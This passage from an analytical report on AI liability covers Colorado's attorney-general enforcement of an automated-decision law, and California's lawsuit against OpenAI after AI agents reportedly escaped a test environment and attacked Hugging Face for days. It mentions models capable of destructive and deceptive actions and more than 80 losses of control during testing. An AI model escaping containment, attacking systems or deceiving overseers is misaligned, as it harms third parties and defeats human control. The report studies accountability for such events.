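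Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, only the state's attorney general can enforce the new duties, which include telling people when software contributed to a decision against them. Until 2030, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing, unless the violation was knowing, was repeated or cannot be fixed. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the work, assuming it would need 0.4 of an extra full-time post, or about 800 hours a year. That would cover four serious investigations a year if each took 200 hours.

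The department has other staff, but it told businesses that it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while they adjust. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects that this promise does not bind the department and that the phrase is undefined. The promise poses a different problem for the public, because a model can harm many people without an intentional or egregious violation, and statistics are most useful in those cases.

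Making the attorney general the only enforcer has advantages. The attorney general can demand documents before suing, doesn't need a judge to certify a class, and can seek penalties without identifying each victim. One office can also apply a new law more consistently than many private plaintiffs with different lawyers. But if that office lacks money or interest, nobody else can enforce the law.

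The act leaves existing discrimination claims in place and may help people who bring them. A developer can be liable under Colorado's discrimination laws when a customer uses its system as intended, and fault is divided according to each company's share. Colorado applicants should therefore not have to argue over whether a vendor is the employer's agent. The act also voids contract terms that make one company cover liability for the other's discrimination, so a vendor can't pass the whole risk to its customers.

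It doesn't fully cover the disputes in the table. It excludes advertising, which would leave out Meta's housing ads, and most of its duties apply to health insurers only as employers.

### When a single event is the whole case

California's suit against OpenAI, filed on November 16, 2026, hardly depends on statistics. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* concerns AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction. In July, agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) puts the number of agents at about 700.

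A single attack is weak evidence of how likely such attacks are. Suppose a company ran 5,000 similar tests in a year and one led to a serious break-in. The 95% range for the true rate would be about one in 200,000 tests to one in 900. If each break-in costs $10 million, the expected loss is between about $250,000 and $56 million a year. The statistics are therefore not enough to determine whether a safeguard that costs $1 million a year is worth the money.

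California relies instead on what OpenAI knew and what it did about it. The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI

- tested models that it knew could take destructive and deceptive actions, with the safeguards of its public products removed
- ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had escaped
- learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it, days later
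- assured the public that its test environments were secure and closely monitored

The state claims that this conduct broke California's law against unfair business practices and created a public nuisance. It wants court orders to stop the practices, along with penalties, repayment of money and surrender of profits.

The second allegation is probably the most important. If logs from June show agents reaching the internet, and no one responded, the state would not need to estimate a probability. Dated records also guard against hindsight bias, the tendency to think an event was more predictable once we know it happened.

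OpenAI told reporters that it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and strengthened its safeguards, according to Smalley's *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026). It also said the suit singles it out over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". That is a fair complaint about whom the state chose to sue, but it could also hurt OpenAI's defense, because if every lab knew of the problem, the attack was easier to foresee. American courts have also long held that an industry's common practice can be careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an appeals court held tugboat owners liable for not carrying working radios, although most tugs had none.

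According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The dates of these incidents are more useful than the total, because incidents before July could show that OpenAI had been warned, while later ones support an order to change its practices now. To turn the total into a rate, an expert would need to know how many tests OpenAI ran and what it counted as a loss of control.

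The penalty will depend on how the court counts violations, since each defendant faces up to $2,500 per violation. If the court counted 80 incidents against two defendants, the total would be at most $400,000. If it counted each of a million customers who saw a misleading statement, the total could reach $2.5 billion for a single defendant.

California moved much faster than most of the private plaintiffs in the table. Within weeks of the attack, 15 states told OpenAI to preserve all material about it, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026), and California sued about four months after the attack. A public interest law group sued OpenAI even sooner, on September 29, as Lotz reported in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (2026). It is easier to act quickly when one company knows that it was attacked and can say when. California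 can demand documents but has not received everything it wants. It says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information" and some redacted messages. OpenAI says it has cooperated constructively.

Another suit over a single severe event raises a similar question about what OpenAI knew. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that British Columbia has sued the company over a mass school shooting, alleging that it failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT.

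### Testing, incident reports and audits

Testing before deployment can prevent harm, which a lawsuit over past decisions cannot do. But testing is poor at detecting rare events. If 10,000 test runs produce no dangerous behavior, the true rate could still be about 0.03%, or 300 cases in a million uses. Testing also can't show how employers will configure a hiring tool or what recruiters will do with its ratings. And testing a dangerous model can cause harm if the test environment is not secure, as the Hugging Face attack showed.

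Incident reports can alert regulators long before a trial, provided that the company notices the incident and discloses it. In this case, KQED reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down on its own. According to California, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 incidents. The difference may have an innocent explanation, such as a narrower definition, but it is a reason for regulators not to treat a voluntary count as complete. Incident reports are also a poor way to find discrimination, because a low rating for one older applicant doesn't look like an incident, even if the model generally gives older applicants low ratings.

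An audit can find that pattern because the auditor examines the totals and doesn't have to wait for a complaint. But it is hard to get companies to undergo audits. Since 2023, New York City has enforced a law that requires independent bias audits of some hiring software. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) found that only 18 of the 391 employers it checked had posted an audit. Some of the others may not have used software that the law covers, but employers largely decide for themselves whether their software is covered, so outsiders can't tell who is breaking the law.

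Michigan's experience is more encouraging, because the unemployment agency finished reviewing its fraud findings more than six years before the class action settlement received final approval. But people who wanted more than a refund still had to sue.
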